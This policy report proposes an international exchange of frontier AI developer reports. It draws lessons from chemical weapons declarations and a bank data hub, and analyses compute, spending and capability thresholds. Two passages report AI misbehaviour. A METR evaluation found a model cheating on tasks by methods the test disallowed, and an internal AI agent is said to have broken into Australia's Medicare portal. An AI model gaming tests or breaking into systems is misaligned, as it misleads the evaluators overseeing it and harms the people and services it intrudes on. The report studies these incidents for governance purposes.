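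The rule for unscheduled chemicals is the most like a compute threshold. A plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of a harmless solvent ingredient has to file a declaration because of what its equipment could make, much as a developer would have to report a large training run before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Both rules cover many harmless cases. The convention partly makes up for this by requiring much less detail from such plants than from those that handle scheduled chemicals.

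### From the plant to other governments

A chemical maker files with its national authority, which checks and combines the filings and submits declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Britain's declarations, for example, draw on information from industry, universities and government bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). They include national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, for which Britain applies no minimum quantity.

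States have until the end of March to declare the previous year's activities. They also declare the coming year's plans, at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 facilities and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 sites. For 2026, the two deadlines for plans fell on 2 October 2025, according to the OPCW (2025), and 1 November, according to a second OPCW note (2025). The UK government met both early, sending its Schedule 1 plans on 20 August and its other plans on 23 September.

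A government can therefore learn of chemical production while it is still planned, whereas the tax authorities' reports cover only past years. For AI, the equivalent would be Mulani and Whittlestone's proposed notice before a training run.

A declaration for a Schedule 2 site lists the site's name, owner, address and main activities, and how much of each chemical it made, processed, consumed, imported or exported. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the site reports its output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. The range shows whether a site is above the inspection threshold while revealing little to competitors about its exact sales. An AI exchange could report training compute in ranges too, though a range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would hide a tenfold difference.

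Other member states receive some of this information automatically and some on request. The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to routinely provide annual declarations to all members, to assure each that the others are complying. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, the lists of declared industrial plant sites go only to states that ask for them. Because all of this information passes through the OPCW, a state does not need a separate agreement with each of the other members.

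The Confidentiality Annex limits what the OPCW may ask for and what happens to it afterwards:

- The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs for its work.
- A state can designate its own information as confidential, and the Director-General can also do so where a leak would harm that state or the working of the convention.
- States that receive confidential information must handle it according to its level of sensitivity.
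- Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue to bind them after they leave, and a commission of member states hears disputes over breaches.

The Confidentiality Annex mostly covers who may see the information and how they must store it. It has weaker rules on use than the tax agreement, which specifies the conclusions an authority may draw from a report.

### Inspections and what they miss

OPCW inspectors check that a site's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the convention, according to the British inspection guide. A Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives its first visit within a year of its first declaration, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW's technical staff choose sites partly at random. The annual limit on these visits for each state is three plus 5 percent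 of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight a year.

Members phased the system in. During the first three years, inspectors prioritized first visits to Schedule 2 sites, and inspections of plants making unscheduled chemicals began only at the end of April 2000. The OPCW used to plan 241 industrial inspections a year, mostly at plants making unscheduled chemicals. The number fell during the pandemic, and the plan was 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. States have declared several thousand industrial sites, so many go years without a visit. The inspections probably work more by deterrence than by frequent checks, since no company above the threshold can rule one out.

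The separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting chemical plants are a useful model for AI. Many plants file a declaration but far fewer have to admit foreign inspectors, which makes the lower threshold easier to accept. States could likewise ask for reports from developers above one level of training compute and reserve data centre visits for a much higher level. Chemical inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they can compare tanks, pipes and delivery records with the declared tonnage, while a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are computing.

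Late and missing declarations are the simplest weakness. By the OPCW's count, 21 of the 24 states with previously declared facilities met the Schedule 1 deadline in October 2025. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reports the status of declarations as of 31 March 2026 and still covers those for 2024, which suggests that some were a year late or had never arrived. States with nothing to report can send a "nil" declaration. Without one, the OPCW cannot tell whether a state has no chemical plants or has failed to send its declaration.

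Another weakness is that two states often declare different amounts for the same shipment. If a German company sells 50 tonnes of a chemical to a Brazilian one, both governments should declare 50 tonnes. According to a chapter on export rules published by the WTO, part of the problem was that states had never agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. In 2008 they agreed on a definition based on physical movement, for use only in these declarations. The OPCW (2022) later added guidance to its declarations handbook on how to discuss mismatches without breaching the confidentiality rules.

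These mismatches are also evidence that the check works, since nobody would notice them if only one side reported. AI developers and the compute providers they rent from could likewise both report the compute rented. Experience with chemical reporting suggests that states would first need to agree on what counts as a training run, and that many discrepancies would come from differences in counting.

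Undeclared plants are a more serious problem, because routine inspections cover only declared sites. The convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but apparently none ever has. Asking for one amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the state that asked.

Each state must make breaches of the convention punishable under its own law, so a company that fails to file can be penalized by its own government. A state that does not correct a violation can itself lose rights within the OPCW. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after OPCW investigators had attributed chemical attacks to its air force and Syria had failed to declare the weapons and facilities involved. That was an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a state whose industrial declarations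 were careless.

### Why bank supervisors began to pool data

Each bank supervisor knew what its own banks were owed, but nobody could add the figures together. Suppose five banks in five countries have each lent $4 billion to the same insurer. Each supervisor sees only a loan that its bank could survive losing, so none of them knows that the banks would lose $20 billion at once if the insurer defaulted.

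In *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (2023), Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, described an early attempt to add up different banks' exposures to the same insurers. In the mid-2000s, large banks were buying highly rated securities and insuring them against default. The trade looked free of risk, so it hardly appeared in reports to senior managers. A few officials at two American agencies compared notes and drew up a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. The column totals showed how much protection the banks together expected from a handful of firms, several of which later went bankrupt.

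During the 2008 crisis, supervisors from several countries used the same kind of table to find their banks' shared exposure to firms such as Lehman Brothers and AIG. They maintained the table and used it again from 2011, when investors began to doubt Greek government debt. It then became the basis of the International Data Hub, which opened in March 2013 at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks.

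An AI exchange might have a similar problem adding up the compute used in the split training runs that worried Trager. A table with developers in the rows and compute providers in the columns would show each developer's total. This idea is an inference from the banking case, and the table would work only if providers knew which developer they were really serving.

### What the Hub receives

The Hub concentrates on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would threaten the financial system well beyond their own country. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, identifies them from a sample of large banks. BIS's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* describes how banks qualify if a score built from reported indicators exceeds a cut-off, though supervisors can also use their judgement. The indicators cover size, links to other institutions,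 how easily others could replace the bank's services, activity abroad and complexity, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu's *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. An entity threshold for AI could use a similar mix, though companies would find a score harder to predict than a revenue figure.

Unlike the official list, the Hub's list leaves out G-SIBs whose home states don't take part and includes a few banks that matter mainly within their own countries. According to Hsu, 25 G-SIBs and five domestically important banks from 11 jurisdictions supplied data in October 2023. Those 25 made up more than 80 percent of all G-SIBs.

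Each bank reports to its home supervisor, which checks the data and passes it to the Hub. The American form, the Federal Reserve's *FR 2510*, also serves the Federal Reserve's own analysis, so the same filing meets a domestic and an international need. The participating authorities built up the content in three phases:

1. From 2013, banks reported their largest credit exposures. Tracy (2016), in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*, puts the number at 50 counterparties per bank. Banks also reported total claims on particular countries and sectors.
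2. The second phase turned to funding. The FSB (2014), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, wanted to know who a bank's largest lenders were and how much it relied on short-term market borrowing.
3. The third phase added the whole balance sheet, broken down by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity.

According to the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022), the third phase had begun in all the relevant jurisdictions by the end of 2021, twelve years after the G20 asked for better data. A plan to include insurance companies was postponed after insurance regulators changed their approach to systemic risk. Governments that hope to start an AI exchange with compute figures and add capability results later should expect the second step to take years, even if they are all willing.

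### Who may see a bank's figures

Banking supervisors and central banks from eleven jurisdictions have signed a memorandum of understanding, called the Multilateral Framework, under which they share this information. Before joining, the participants assessed one another's confidentiality rules. The framework allows access only for specific purposes, such as supervising banks and watching for risks to the financial system as a whole. A governance group of the participating authorities monitors compliance and decides on changes.

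Staff at the Hub analyse the data and send the authorities standard reports on a regular schedule, drawn from monthly and quarterly datasets. The authorities cannot browse the database themselves. An authority that wants something else can make a special request, but the home authorities must first agree in writing. The Hub therefore combines automatic exchange of a fixed set of reports with exchange on request for anything else.

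Access to the reports widened with each phase. At the launch, the FSB (2013) limited them to participating national supervisors. The slides *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data* (Rahmouni-Rousseau, 2014) show central banks joining in the second phase, and the BIS, the FSB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the third. Those three international bodies receive only aggregated data, while the participating supervisors see the banks' names. Tracy counted seeing the names as an advantage because it makes weak points easier to spot.

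Confidentiality was still difficult. Tissot and Bese Goksu point out that a report on one bank can identify a customer that another authority supervises, or that no authority supervises. National rules also differ, and much of the data on banks' claims on whole countries and sectors is already public in the United States but more strictly protected in other jurisdictions. Tissot and Bese Goksu conclude that participants have to build trust in stages, succeeding at each step before they attempt the next.

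### Whether supervisors use it

The evidence that the Hub is useful comes mainly from people who run it or work for its members. Hsu said the forerunner of its reports was the only way authorities could see the whole picture during the European debt crisis. The IMF and FSB say German authorities use data on the largest financial institutions, along with several other datasets, to trace links between banks and test how shocks such as the pandemic might spread. These accounts show that officials read the data, but not that it has prevented a bank failure. Nobody seems to have measured its effect the way economists have measured the effect of tax reporting.

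Even supporters of sharing bank data across borders have been cautious about its benefits. Tracy said in 2016 that it was hard to tell whether the data would change policy debates or supervision. Hsu thought the reports mattered less than the conversations supervisors had to have with each other to produce and interpret them. If he is right, an AI exchange that only moved files between ministries would miss much of the benefit.

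Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Rahmouni-Rousseau described a trade-off between keeping data confidential and making the most of it. The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) reports that some relevant data did not exist and that other data could not be shared with its working group. This finding concerns bank data in general, not the Hub specifically. But the working group came from the FSB's own member institutions, so an outside researcher would have had even less chance of getting the data.

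### What an AI exchange could borrow

The Hub shows that governments will share sensitive data on named companies if the group is small and each member has something to lose from a leak. A supervisor that mishandled a foreign bank's figures would endanger the secrecy of its own banks' figures. Few companies develop frontier AI, but most countries have no such developer, so a group limited to home regulators would exclude Australia and other countries without one.

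The Hub's compromise of giving outsiders aggregated data would work badly for AI developers. A total for 30 banks reveals little about any one of them, but if a total covered six developers and five of their figures were already known, an outsider could work out the sixth by subtraction.

The convention deals with outsiders better, because any state can join and receive other members' declarations, even if it has no chemical industry. It can be this open partly because declarations give a plant's location and roughly what it makes, but not how to make it. Governments might share compute figures on similar terms. Detailed results from tests of hacking or weapons skills look more like the Hub's data, and governments would probably want to share them with a smaller group.

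| | Chemical Weapons Convention | International Data Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yearly quantity of a chemical, with separate levels for declaration and inspection | Systemic importance of the bank, if its home authority takes part |
| Filer | The company operating the plant | The bank |
| First recipient | National authority, which declares to the OPCW | Home supervisor, which sends the data to the Hub |
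| Onward recipients | All member states, some data routinely and site lists on request | Participating authorities, with bank names; the BIS, FSB and IMF, in aggregate |
| Checking | National authority, comparison of trade figures, OPCW inspections | Home supervisor, which is responsible for data quality |
| Sanction | National penalties for companies; loss of rights in the OPCW for states | The supervisor's powers over the bank; Tracy describes no penalty for an authority that misuses data |

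## Which developers would have to report

An exchange of AI reports needs a rule for which developers must file. Two governments applying the rule to the same company should get the same answer, and the company should know that answer before it starts training. The tax authorities do this with a single revenue threshold of 750 million euros. AI laws and proposals use three kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used to make a model, the size of the company, and the model's capabilities.

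Which developers would have to report depends partly on what "frontier AI" means. Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops in 2023, say the term can refer either to the most advanced models of the day or to every model above a certain level of danger. Under the first meaning, older models drop off the list of frontier models as better ones overtake them, while under the second the list keeps growing. Toner and Fist preferred the first because they wanted governments to see where the technology was heading. An exchange of reports has much the same purpose, but the fixed compute thresholds in current laws produce a list that keeps growing.

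### Working out a model's training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 500 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about six operations per parameter: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the parameters should change. The total is

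6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually reached and the time they ran. If 40,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second run at 35 percent of it for 91 days, or about 7.86 million seconds, the total is

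40,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (7.86 × 10^6) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Real estimates will rarely match this well. The factor of six applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Chip records also include crashed runs and abandoned experiments, which may not count towards the threshold.

In this example, the model exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even without reinforcement learning, but only with it does the total exceed the 10^26 threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. California's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the European guidelines count all compute that adds to the model's abilities. The law firm Davis Polk reads New York's law as also including later training and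 fine-tuning. A country with a 10^26 threshold that counted only the initial run would not require a report from this developer.

Such differences will matter more as developers put more of their compute into the later stages of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that these stages took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from the roughly 1 percent that was once normal. In the example, the later stages take 18 percent.

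Even regulators that agree to count reinforcement learning can disagree about what else to count. Under the European guidelines, a developer that generates its own training data must count the compute used to generate it, unless the data are publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or, in distillation, the training of the larger "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate. California's definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but doesn't mention generated data.

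Suppose that generating the model's attempts took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, three quarters of the reinforcement learning compute in the example, and adjusting its parameters took the rest. A regulator that counted only the adjustments would get a total of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. The Commission uses this narrower count for models without systemic risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a legal definition would also have to account for runs that crash and restart from a saved copy, repeating some of the work. A future model might also keep learning while people use it, so its training would have no clear end.

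The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. For a reported 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could lie between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the European threshold, but a state with a threshold of 10^26 that allowed the same error could not be sure whether the developer had crossed it.

### The triggers in current law

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the European and American state laws in July 2026. The triggers and dates in its comparison are:

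| Law | Compute threshold | Company test | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions in both directions | None | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | January 2027; some duties from January 2028 |

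South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for its safety duties.

The European legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that they do. A developer can try to rebut this presumption with test results or forecasts, but it can't rely on its safety measures, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

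The European and Californian triggers can both apply before training ends. A developer filing in Europe has to estimate its compute before the main run, because it has already planned and booked the chips by then. California's definition covers anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. The developer in the example would therefore have to count its planned reinforcement learning, even though the main run alone would stay below the threshold.

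The laws differ more over models that a company keeps to itself. The European rules apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, while California's definition depends on training and doesn't require a release. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one, so an exchange triggered by market release could have missed it.

California's revenue test counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates (companies under common control). A developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue still has some duties. New York originally defined "large" developers by compute but later adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*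 (2026) explains that New York does not count companies as frontier developers if they only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

A company that retrains someone else's model is harder to classify. Under the European guidelines, it becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, that is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would then reach the limit with about an eleventh of the compute because the original developer had kept its figure secret.

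A company that crosses this limit with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to be that large. An exchange could help when figures are unknown, since a regulator with the original developer's report could tell a modifier whether it had crossed the limit.

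### How many models and companies are above the thresholds

The most recent count comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In May 2026 it found three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. It used data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models.

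These numbers are probably too low. All three of the largest models date from 2025, and developers often don't publish enough information for anyone to estimate the compute of newer ones. A longer list by Epoch AI, which stops around the middle of 2025, already has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch gives no figure for eight of them, but infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they must be above the threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models were too.

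The same list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, although CSIS counts the model as exceeding it. Where a developer gives too few details about a model, Epoch often estimates its compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch checked this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A European regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly put the model above its threshold.

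Outsiders cannot reliably tell who has to file. CSIS concludes that California's law would apply in practice only to xAI and OpenAI, while METR also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies covered by the frontier laws. A partner regulator would have the same difficulty. Under the tax rules, subsidiaries must name the company that files for their group. An AI exchange would need an equivalent, such as a list of expected filers that home regulators share each year.

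The number of companies and home states matters as much to an exchange as the number of models. By a count of Epoch's list, twelve developers made the 33 models. Seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Only xAI and Anthropic would have met a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch calls its estimate for Anthropic's model speculative. On those figures, four countries would have had reports to send at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only one at 10^26.

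The number of models covered will grow if the thresholds stay where they are. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The number of developers should grow more slowly because each can train many models. One annual report per developer would therefore be easier to manage than one per model.

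### Why compute is an imperfect guide

Regulators use training compute as a first filter because it usually rises with capability and is fairly easy to measure. Toner and Fist add that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, since training runs that large are so expensive.

The exact figure is less well supported. CSIS traces the 10^26 threshold in American state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had shown models above this threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

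The weakness of that approach became clear in September 2024, about two weeks before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and Epoch estimates that its training compute was below even the European threshold. Models of this kind also perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

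Epoch AI has also concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

A fixed threshold also covers too many models as time passes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that matched the compute of the largest models when it was set would be only a sixteenth of what the largest models use two years later. Reports on models near the threshold would then take up regulators' time but give them little information about the frontier.

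Developers may also try to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers split large payments into smaller ones to avoid a report. An AI developer could limit a model's training to 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or use a large model to train a smaller one by distillation. Some multinational groups seem to have responded to the tax threshold in the same way.

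These weaknesses matter less when compute is used to trigger reporting than when it is used to measure danger. A developer that crosses the threshold with a harmless model has to fill in a form, which is a much smaller burden than having to stop training. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and the threshold is most likely to miss small models trained by efficient methods.

### Thresholds based on the company

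Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would solve much of this by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that the threshold could be based on compute spending alone.

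One advantage of basing the reporting rule on companies rather than training runs is that companies change more slowly than training methods. Legislators who don't follow the technical literature can still tell which companies are spending billions on AI. They also don't need to decide whether discarded training data or a restarted run counts towards a compute total.

Many dangers don't come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or one of its employees might sabotage its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons working with a weaker model that has such knowledge. Someone who read reports on the agent alone would miss the danger.

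The argument about timing matters most for an exchange. If developers report on each new model, a regulator has to decide what counts as new, which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company should instead disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities it has found in any of its models, and make extra disclosures around major decisions. This suits automatic exchange because the home regulator also sends its reports on a fixed schedule.

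One of the two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries so that none reached $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. This is convincing within one country, but a home regulator may not be able to tell who controls a foreign affiliate. The OECD found that American authorities often can't tell who owns a company, which suggests that the difficulty is real.

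Ball and Ramakrishnan find the other objection more troubling. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a threshold based on spending will miss many of the companies that matter. They admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still pose risks and need separate rules, which is reasonable but leaves out smaller developers.

Who must report also depends on whether the company test uses revenue or AI research spending. A start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and spends it on training before it has anything to sell would have to report under a spending test but not under a revenue test. A government laboratory might also have no revenue. But accountants have long experience measuring revenue, whereas companies could disagree about which engineers at a search or car company work on general AI. Governments would need a common definition of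 AI research spending before they could use it in an exchange.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold is based directly on what governments care about. If they worry about hacking, they could require a report on any model that passes a certain hacking test, however small the model or its developer. This would cover the efficient models that compute and spending thresholds miss.

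Test results are hard to turn into a legal threshold, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated by passing tasks using methods the test did not allow. METR's estimate of its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

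If the law required a report on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be far below the threshold under the strictest scoring method and far above it under the other two. None of the three methods is obviously correct, because a model that cheats has not done the task, but finding a way around a test may show considerable skill. A company's lawyers would certainly point out that METR did not regard the figures as robust.

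Outsiders' estimates of a FLOP count can also be wrong by a factor of two, but the developer has the records to produce a more accurate count. METR's figures for Sol differed by a factor of more than 20, even though it had the test results. Two regulators could avoid disagreement by adopting the same test and scoring rules, but they would have to replace the test whenever models became too capable for it to measure.

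Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold could discourage testing. If a bad result brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it, and governments currently depend on developers for much of what they know. Test results also arrive late, since some dangerous abilities appear only during training. Before a run begins, a developer can calculate how much compute it will use but can only forecast the model's abilities.

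These problems are smaller if capability tests do not decide who files. A developer above a compute or spending threshold has to report whatever its test results, so it gains less by avoiding the tests. Regulators could also use test results to add an exceptional model to the list. The European Commission can do this after weighing several kinds of evidence.

### Combining the triggers

Each trigger has gaps that another could fill, and legislators have tried several combinations. SB 1047 required both 10^26 FLOP and a training cost of at least $100 million, so that it would not cover more and more small developers as compute became cheaper. According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's law had a separate test for distilled models, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model. Legislators later dropped this test, which would have left out small models made by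 other techniques.

Michigan's proposed HB 4668 would apply when a developer has spent more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on compute for all its models over the past 12 months. The bill would therefore cover a large developer's smaller models but exempt a university that trained only one $8 million model.

Four invented cases show how the rules differ:

- An established company trains a flagship model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It has $20 billion in revenue and spends $10 billion a year on AI research.
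- The same company trains a small but capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, at a cost of $8 million.
- A start-up with no revenue trains a model as large as the flagship and spends $2 billion a year on AI research.
- A low-cost laboratory trains a capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP for $8 million. It spends $60 million a year on compute and $100 million on AI research.

| Case | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | $1 billion in AI research | Michigan's two spending tests |
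|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's flagship model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company's small model | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up's large model | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory's small model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The second column corresponds to California's stricter tier, but the start-up would still have the lighter duties in that state. The European threshold of 10^25 would give the same results as the first column. None of the four rules covers the laboratory, which would be covered only by a decision about its particular model.

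Requiring developers to meet both a compute and a revenue threshold shortens the list and leaves out the start-up, which may be one of the developers foreign governments know least about. A rule that required either 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion in research spending would cover the first three cases. This looks like the better combination for an exchange, provided the home regulator could also add developers like the laboratory. No law or proposal discussed here uses exactly that rule.

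According to Toner and Fist, a regulator can start with a narrow definition and add models, or start with a broad one and let developers apply for exemptions. Either approach can work within one country. In an exchange between governments, exemptions are harder to trust, because a government could excuse its own leading company and its partners would see only that no report had arrived. Partners have less reason to object to additions, which give them more information than they were promised.

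### Changing the threshold across borders

Each law has its own process for changing the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add other indicators. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to its definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider international standards, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

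If governments made these changes separately, the exchange would develop gaps. Suppose California raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP while the EU kept 10^25. European regulators would still consider the 1.1 × 10^26 model in the earlier example a systemic risk, but California would no longer require the developer to report it. Other partners that relied on American reports would receive nothing about it.

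States could prevent this by writing a common threshold into their agreement, which each could lower at home but not raise. The tax agreement treats its revenue threshold in roughly this way, and that figure has not changed since 2015. Governments could not wait that long to update a threshold for AI developers. The revision of the bank account standard will take four to seven years to take effect in the exchanges. If training compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow 256-fold in four years.

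A faster method would be to let a committee of the participating regulators revise the figure each year. The new figure would take effect unless a set share of governments objected. Alternatively, the agreement could contain a formula, such as one tenth of the largest training run that any developer had reported. The exchange itself would supply the data. However, anyone who saw the new threshold could multiply it by ten and learn the size of the largest run, which its developer might regard as a trade secret. The committee could round the figure to the nearest power of ten, but the threshold would then stay the same for years before jumping tenfold.

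## What developers already report, and to whom

Whatever threshold governments chose, an exchange would be cheaper to start if regulators could pass on filings they already receive. Frontier developers do file a good deal. The fullest reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. American states mostly make developers publish documents, and collect private reports only on incidents and on models in internal use. The main mandatory filings stood as follows in December 2026:

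| Filing | Recipient | Deadline | Main penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | Two weeks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU model report | AI Office | Before release in the EU | As above, for breaching the AI Act | As above |
| EU serious incident report | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above | As above |
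| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days. Internal use: every three months | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | Incidents: 72 hours | Similar to California's | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Incidents: 72 hours. Disclosure statement: every year | Similar to California's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a statement | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |
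| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Left to the ministry's rules | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| China's algorithm registry | Cyberspace Administration of China | 10 days after launch | Suspension, and fines of up to 100,000 yuan | In force |

### Filings with the European AI Office

European reporting can start before a model is finished. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the AI Act's notification procedure, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the systemic-risk threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will. A developer that commits on 1 March to a training run far above the threshold would therefore have until 15 March, even if the run lasted all summer. The notification must include evidence that the model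 qualifies, normally including a figure for training compute. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation if it has new evidence.

Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation. The Act's annexes require it to cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute and training time, plus evaluation results for systemic-risk models. The provider keeps this documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request, so an exchange that relied on it would first need someone to collect it routinely.

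The model report under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to what an exchange would need. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Before a signatory puts a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation. The report also covers how the company identified and analysed the risks, what safeguards it added, how outside evaluators were involved, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories also submit a framework describing how they manage such risks in general. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show that it complies in some other way.

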